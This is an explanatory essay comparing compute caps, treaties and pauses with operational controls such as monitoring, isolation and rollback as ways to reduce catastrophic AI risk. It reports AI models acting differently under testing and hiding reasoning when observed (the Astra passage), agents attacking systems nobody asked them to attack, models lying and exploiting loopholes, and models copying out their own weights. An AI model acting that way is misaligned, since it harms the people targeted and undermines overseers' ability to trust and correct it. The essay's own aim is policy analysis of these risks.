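# Limiting compute or running AI more carefully: which better reduces catastrophic risk?

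## What compute is, and what it means to run AI carefully

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Many researchers and officials worry that such systems could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the collapse of essential systems, or a lasting loss of human control. Some want to restrict the calculations by making chips scarcer or the largest projects smaller. Others would focus on how companies test, monitor, repair and retire the AI systems they build.

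In AI, "compute" means computing power. It covers the calculations that go into building or running an AI system and, loosely, the chips that perform them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Governments find chips easier to count and withhold than the other two because chips sit in buildings and draw power, while data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost.

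The basic unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training runs are measured by their total FLOP, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second.

### One model from training to withdrawal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a new chatbot into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it text from the internet. Pre-training comes next. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction a little better. This continues for weeks or months,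 over trillions of tokens and on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. The company trains it further on worked examples, human ratings of its answers, and mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive. It also reports that since January 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. The word "training" covers both pre-training and post-training.

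Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but popular models answer hundreds of millions of people, and newer "reasoning" models work through long chains of intermediate steps before replying.

A company's own staff are often the first to use its models. This use within the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes internally deployed models writing code, generating training data, helping to evaluate other models and maintaining the infrastructure the next model will depend on. A model with goals its makers did not intend, or one that an intruder had tampered with, could plant weaknesses in that code or poison its successor's training data. *AI Behind Closed Doors*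 (April 2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California and the European Union have since begun to require some reporting on it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts a company must give.

Before release, the company adds other software to the model, such as filters that block harmful requests, a web browser, or tools that let it act as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. The company can then keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Later updates use further training or fresh databases, and need far less compute than a new pre-training run. Withdrawing a model takes almost no compute. The company can end public access to a hosted model by switching it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model because other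 people already have copies.

The big training run takes less than half of a company's compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23 and 12 percent. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, so the final runs' share of the computation may be somewhat higher.

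Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. If final training runs took the same share of research and development compute as in 2024, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute. Anthropic used a larger share for research and development. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. A rule that applies only to final training runs therefore covers a small part of what a developer does with its chips.

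### Estimating the compute in a training run

A simple rule gives the compute in a training run to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the six comes from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, in effect one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the error, they then work backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

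Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is very close to this one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the rule's answer for this model with a detailed count that allows for the length of the training texts, which came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The two differed by about 6 percent.

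One can also calculate the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed they achieve. That fraction is between 20 and 60 percent in training. At 40 percent, the 16,384 H100 chips Meta used would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish the worked example in about 64 days. An inspector who knows the size of a data centre and how long it was busy can therefore check a developer's declared figure without seeing the model's design.

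Many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters. The rule counts only these active parameters, so using the total would overstate training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one twenty-eighth of that in the worked example, though the two models have about the same total number of parameters.

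A model's compute figure also depends on what developers count. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Through this last technique, called distillation, a small model can gain a good deal of ability while its own compute figure stays low. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, so a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability each year.

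### What people mean by limiting compute

People use the phrase for at least four different policies, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides mean different ones.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act contains one. A threshold does not by itself limit compute, because a developer that files the paperwork and does the tests may train as large a model as it can afford. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. These are frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability yet reached.

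A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. It limits only the size of each run, so unless the law adds other restrictions, a company can still train many models just below the cap and use as much compute as it likes for inference.

Hardware limits restrict how many chips factories make, who may buy them, or how many may work together in one cluster. American export controls on chips for China are the main existing example. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, discusses a narrower limit, in which chips could exchange data at high speed with only a small number of others. This would make huge training runs difficult without affecting small jobs, but the paper notes that nobody makes such chips yet. Hardware limits restrict inference as well as training, and a limit on total production would affect many users beyond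 the best-known AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

A rule on how a company divides its compute doesn't change the total. It might cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, or reserve a share for safety work, but restricting one use frees chips for another. Charnock and colleagues propose a milder measure, which is to have companies disclose what proportion of their internal inference goes to models doing AI research. Disclosure would not restrict how companies use compute, and they concede that a published shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up too.

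Caps and hardware limits could also be used for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Heim and colleagues mention that a government could also do this by buying a large reserve of compute and releasing more or less of it into the economy.

### Maintenance and deployment discipline

Running AI more carefully, the alternative to limiting compute, has no settled name. It consists of operational controls, which are measures an operator applies to a system. Most of them would be familiar to anyone who has run a chemical plant or a large website.

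The first step is testing the model before release, for instance by having specialists try to get its help with making a pathogen and seeing how far they get. The controls need testing too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Isolation means that a coding agent works inside a computer with no route to the internet or to the company's model weights. Monitoring means that a second program reads what the agent does and alerts a person if, for instance, the agent tries to switch off its own logs. Access limits restrict who may use the model. For example, a company might let only forty senior engineers use an untested one.

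In a staged release, a company might give a model that is good at finding software flaws to a few hundred security teams, and open it to everyone only after those teams have had time to patch. Repair means fixing safeguards after they fail. American and British government testers, for example, found ways around filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Rollback is faster but cruder. If an update makes a medical chatbot give wrong doses, the operator can restore last week's version within the hour. Incident reporting informs people outside the company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must report a serious incident if its model's weights leak or the model copies its own weights out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for such reporting on the grounds that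 even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm.

A company can have all of these controls and still run its systems badly. Staff can ignore alarms or let exceptions granted for one urgent week become permanent. Maintenance and deployment discipline means keeping the controls working at all times, and holding back or withdrawing a system when they fail. Holding back or withdrawing a system is harder, because the company must give up revenue or a lead over its rivals based on a warning. Outside authorities can provide some of the pressure to do so. Since August 2026, for example, the European Commission has had the power to ask a developer to recall a model from the market.

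Several imperfect controls can protect better than one good control, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and describes how developers layer safeguards during training, at deployment and after release.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which the system obeys a user who wants to do harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a water supply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

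Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This doesn't require a malicious user, and it could begin before release, during internal deployment, when a model may have access to the code and data used to develop its successors.

If a power grid, hospital network or payment system relies on an AI system, an ordinary mistake by the AI could spread faster than operators can catch it, even if nobody misuses the AI and it has no aims of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both accidents like this and loss of control as malfunctions. This section distinguishes them because such an accident can happen only if someone has decided to connect the model to a system like the grid, while loss of control might not require that decision.

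A cap on compute could keep some dangerous systems from being built, which would help against all three of these routes, if danger rises with training compute and governments can enforce the cap. Careful operation can make existing systems safer, including small ones that no cap would cover, if companies keep it up when it costs them money. No AI catastrophe has yet tested either approach, so the evidence has to come from smaller incidents, experiments, and industries with longer records of disaster. The remaining questions are which approach lowers the risk of catastrophe more, and whether a government or a company has to choose between them.

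## The case for limiting compute

Most people who want to limit compute start from the fact that AI systems have become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them. They argue that nobody can yet show that a much stronger model would be safe, and that some of the failures it might cause could never be undone. They conclude that developers should not train such a model until someone can show that it is safe, and that the practical way to enforce this is to control the chips.

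A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty based on this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt would last until developers could build such a system safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

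### The argument step by step

The link between compute and capability is long established. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing by a factor of less than a hundred over the same period. The rest of the growth came from bigger budgets and bigger clusters.

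Developers kept paying because the results kept coming. When researchers measure how badly a language model predicts the next word, they find that the error falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly as

error ∝ compute^(−a)

where a is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about the same percentage. Researchers call this a scaling law. It is a poorer guide to particular skills, some of which have appeared suddenly in larger models, although critics put part of the suddenness down to all-or-nothing scoring. A developer can forecast its next model's error rate without knowing whether that model will be able to break into a bank's network. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes any particular limit hard to justify. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities,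 and they propose a low cap for that reason.

A limit on compute could work even if most large models turned out to be harmless, but it would fail if someone could build a dangerous model with little compute.

The second step in the argument is that developers cannot fully explain or control their own models. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can look for the line at fault, but training sets a model's hundreds of billions of weights automatically. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal. They point out that developers have failed to solve easier problems. Users can still word requests to get past a model's safeguards, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues think success at alignment, which means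 getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, is far from guaranteed, and that this is enough to justify a halt. They do not claim to have proved that the problem will remain unsolved.

Safety tests have also become harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk, reports that when researchers tested OpenAI's model Astra, it detected that it was in a test about half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These findings don't show that Astra is dangerous, but they do show that good test results can leave it unclear whether a model is safe, which is all the second step requires.

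The third step separates recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive an AI-assisted war or engineered pandemic, but they do not think it could recover from AI systems capable enough to take power from humans permanently. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but the first serious failure with such systems might leave nobody able to learn from it.

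Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that most regulation penalises people after they cause harm, which works poorly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. They conclude that controls imposed before harm occurs can be appropriate for catastrophic risks, though they do not call for a ban.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. These estimates are experts' guesses, with no record of past cases to check them against.

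### Why chips are the point of control

To enforce a ban on training, inspectors need something they can find and count. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute suitable for this, and compare it with the other inputs to an AI system.

Compute is detectable because it takes up space and uses power, while data and algorithms leave no comparable trace. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. An operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of a building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

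A chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them. Nobody can keep others from using a published algorithm. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Owners can keep data private, but once it gets out, they can't stop others from using it either.

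Third, compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. A research team's talent is much harder to measure, since citation counts vary between fields and favour older scientists.

Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips, a bottleneck that data doesn't have. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

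Their ratings, which also cover the finished model, are as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Researchers made these judgements in early 2024, and the supply chain could change. The judgements also support much milder policies than a ban. Sastry and colleagues recommend no specific policy and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts from a similar point but proposes a much stronger measure, a "Compute Pause Button", which is a worldwide system for preventing training runs above a critical size.

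### Why the limit falls on training

A trained model is much harder to find and measure than the chips that produced it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, bases an argument on this difference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. The weights of the largest open-weight models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. About 13 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold those weights, and the MIRI treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. Inspectors could therefore catch every large training run and still miss a stolen model running in an office.

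Barnett doubts that anyone could confirm that a developer had obeyed a government order to delete a dangerous model. During training, developers spread copies of the weights across many chips and save the model repeatedly, so many copies exist before training ends. An insider could keep one, and even an honest developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival country. Barnett concludes that governments would have to monitor the developer's chips from then on, though even that might not help if someone had already taken a copy.

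Sastry and colleagues add that a single use of a model can cause great harm. If someone uses a model once to design a new pathogen, the design can spread without the model. A rule that covers only the riskiest or most widespread uses could miss such a use. They want regulators to oversee both development and deployment. Barnett goes further and concludes that a successful system of control would most likely have to prevent the training of such models. 80,000 Hours raises the same problem with safety checkpoints that take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability, because by then the model exists and thieves may be able to steal it.

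Barnett acknowledges that the difference between training and running a model depends on current methods. If a reasoning model were dangerous only when it ran on thousands of chips, a thief with 16 chips could do much less with a stolen copy, and inspectors could watch the large clusters. The copy could still matter a great deal if it could help design a better model.

Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is also very broad. It includes models that could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to do so. Barnett does not consider existing systems dangerous by this definition, but sees no reliable way to recognise the point of no return in advance. The paper therefore recommends acting early, by tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, so that governments could impose a halt later.

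### What a delay is for

Many supporters of a slowdown want time for specific work. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

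The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to set up regulators and track large pools of compute. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue, as could the use of AI products already on the market. OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of their compute. The signatories replied that this point had come, but the leading labs did not pause.

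Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. Current models also give researchers much more to study, and he believes that an extra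 year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

This reply to the 2023 objection is a problem for anyone who wants to stop early. If researchers learn most from models that can deceive and cheat, a halt in 2023 would have left them with weaker models that taught them less. A delay would be most useful once models are capable enough to learn from but still weak enough to contain, and nobody knows how long that period will last. Barnett also faces a problem if AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, because some existing models may then meet Barnett's definition of dangerous, and a limit on training would come too late for those.

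Amodei wants AI developers to slow down rather than stop, and says they could do so together without giving up commercial advantage. His company, Anthropic, is one of the leading developers, so it has an obvious interest in a slowdown on those terms.

Employees of the leading AI companies made a more cautious request in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The 1,224 signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.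 According to an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, almost 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind had signed.

The signatories wanted government help because each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if they cooperated. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the letter does not mention compute, so signing it is not an endorsement of compute limits.

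### A ban, a long pause or the option of one

Those who want a ban put the burden of proof on developers and set no end date. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety, and would never allow them if alignment proves impossible. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, called in the magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence. He argued that governments must act before better algorithms and chips make secret development impossible to detect.

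Most of these bans are conditional. A 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

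The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a long pause with a plan for ending it. Its scenario *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would move almost all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. They would let AI reach roughly the level of the best human experts, then hold it there for about a decade while those systems worked on alignment under guard.

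Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a country might eventually build something dangerous with the rest. Better technology would also make secret projects easier. The group still considers a stricter alternative, a delay of more than 25 years, to be a serious proposal that might even be better.

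Other people want only the ability to pause. The July letter's signatories request nothing more, and Barnett's paper recommends nothing more for now, although the MIRI treaty goes much further. Soares thought the letter was too soft because its signatories made the problem sound more manageable than it is. In Soares's view, security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence.

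### Which premises opponents reject

Some critics of compute limits deny that compute is a good enough guide to danger. Heim and colleagues, who favour using compute to govern AI, concede that it can be a poor guide for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. More efficient algorithms could also let developers do more under the same limit.

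Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to a slowdown is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. People who favour careful operation may accept that the danger is real but still reject a slowdown, because they think developers can learn to manage stronger models by testing and containing them, without first proving that they are safe.

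Everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence might provide that advance, but the old and the gravely ill have the least time to wait for it. Delay would therefore do irreversible harm, which anyone calling for it has to weigh against the risk of building superintelligence too soon.

Another objection to pausing software progress while chips accumulate is that the pause might break down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030, while the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use the extra chips to advance much faster than before. Limiting the supply of chips would be one answer to this objection. A participant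 in the online discussion of *AI 2040* suggested doing that, and guessed that heavy restrictions on chips could provide 15 to 30 more years even if algorithms kept improving.

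## How the proposed compute limits would work

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written one of the most detailed proposals for limiting compute, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with specific numbers, which they describe as best guesses. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto, and a technical body under the council would carry out inspections. Other countries could join, and those that didn't would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members.

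### The MIRI treaty

The treaty divides training runs by size. Anyone may do a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the inspectors. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first show the technical body its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

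Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, which leaves some room for algorithms to improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have exceeded the limit. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 38 times the permitted amount.

The ban would be hard to enforce if people could gather chips in secret, so the treaty also covers hardware. Within 120 days, each country must find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared data centre. It must update its list of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Owners keep their chips, but someone with a small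 cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Factories can keep making AI chips under inspection, but the council may cap their yearly output so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

Inspectors inside the data centres would check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to check that it gives the declared result. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training more than inference because, with the methods of 2025, training moves far more data between chips. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

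The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A single invention can have a larger effect. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. If research continued freely, inspectors would have to search for smaller clusters every year, and eventually for home computers. The treaty therefore restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays unrestricted. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work, which may be feasible because the top AI companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

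A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for an inspection, and if the council approves, the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would therefore also have to rely on its own intelligence services. Penalties begin with sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined, to prevent superintelligence. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

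Models already in use would keep running. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people already had copies of many of them. The treaty would limit only their further training, through a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that allows about 42 billion tokens of further training, compared with the 15 trillion that might be used to pre-train it. A developer could therefore still correct many faults, though any correction above 10^22 FLOP would need the inspectors' approval. If further training could not fix a fault, the developer would need an exemption to train a replacement on the same scale.

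Scher and colleagues could be lenient toward existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. Amodei's account of AI-assisted progress in 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. According to Barnett, if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor inference too. They could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. With either method, they would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise treats restricting training and restricting inference as separate abilities, and authorities might need both.

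### The arithmetic of detection

A short calculation connects the treaty's ban on large training runs with its limit on unregistered clusters. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Sixteen of these chips running for a year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, perform:

16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a fifth of 10^24, so someone with the largest unregistered cluster would need about five years to reach the treaty's ban threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the evader stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles the chip's peak speed, and gets 50 percent of that peak. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 18 days at the slower speed and about a week at the faster one. The treaty therefore cannot stop people from doing medium-sized runs in private, and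 it relies on those runs being fairly harmless.

An evader in a hurry needs more chips. To perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, takes:

10^24 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 290 chips

A cluster of about 36 ordinary servers with eight chips each would be 18 times the size the treaty lets people keep unregistered. But it would still be far harder to find than a frontier data centre.

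William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If the chips were only as fast as H100s, 100,000 of them would have performed between 4 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, several hundred times the MIRI limit. Someone with 16 H100s would need two to three thousand years to do as much. Newer chips are faster, so Astra's total is probably higher.

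Better algorithms could close this gap much sooner. If the compute needed to train an Astra-level model fell by two-thirds each year, then in a little over seven years 16 chips could train one in a year. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the wait to about two years. Neither rate is certain to continue for that long, but even the slower one would make a fixed limit obsolete well within the decades that a halt might last, so the treaty would also restrict research.

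### Higher caps

Miotti (2023) proposed a treaty built around a compute cap before the MIRI draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Miotti's treaty would have banned the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and required countries to prepare for emergencies and protect whistleblowers. In 2025, Miotti and several co-authors returned to the subject in *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published another plan, *Keep the Future Human*.

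Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in these two plans with those in the MIRI treaty and the Compute Pause Button:

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans computing speed above | Licenses or monitors speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
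| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The 10^25 figure for the Compute Pause Button is less firm than it looks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions it as an example from other regulatory proposals, in which exceeding it brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, nevertheless lists it as the threshold for a ban. The earlier paper gives more detail on how to revise a limit than on where to set it. Regulators would give models a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. They could then build the limit into the chips, for instance with tamper-proof caps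 on the number of operations, or with licences that a chip needs to keep working.

The 10^27 FLOP caps in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both leave frontier developers much more freedom than the MIRI treaty, but *A Narrow Path* is considerably stricter of the two because its speed limit is lower. If that limit applied to a training cluster's peak speed, the largest legal cluster would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months and take about eight years to reach 10^27. The largest cluster allowed under *Keep the Future Human* could reach 10^27 in less than ten months. Astra's training run would have been far too large for the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* and at least close to the limit in *Keep the Future Human*.

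A cap at this level would hold the largest runs near their present size, while the MIRI treaty would force developers back to runs smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. The higher cap is easier for companies to accept, but it relies on today's biggest runs being safe, or on licensing to catch those that are not. Both plans require a licence for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, which would cover every frontier model.

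A ban on training does not directly affect models that companies have already trained. Limits on computing speed, however, can affect them, because a data centre doing inference may be as fast as one doing training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the licensing rule in *A Narrow Path* also covers any modification that makes an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute the change takes. A developer therefore could not avoid scrutiny by improving an old model in many small steps, but regulators would have to decide which updates count as improvements.

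### The hardwired pause

All these caps leave the world with a large stock of chips that could be used to exceed them. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on a different approach, called a "hardwired" pause. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in their interview with Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. The pause might last about ten years.

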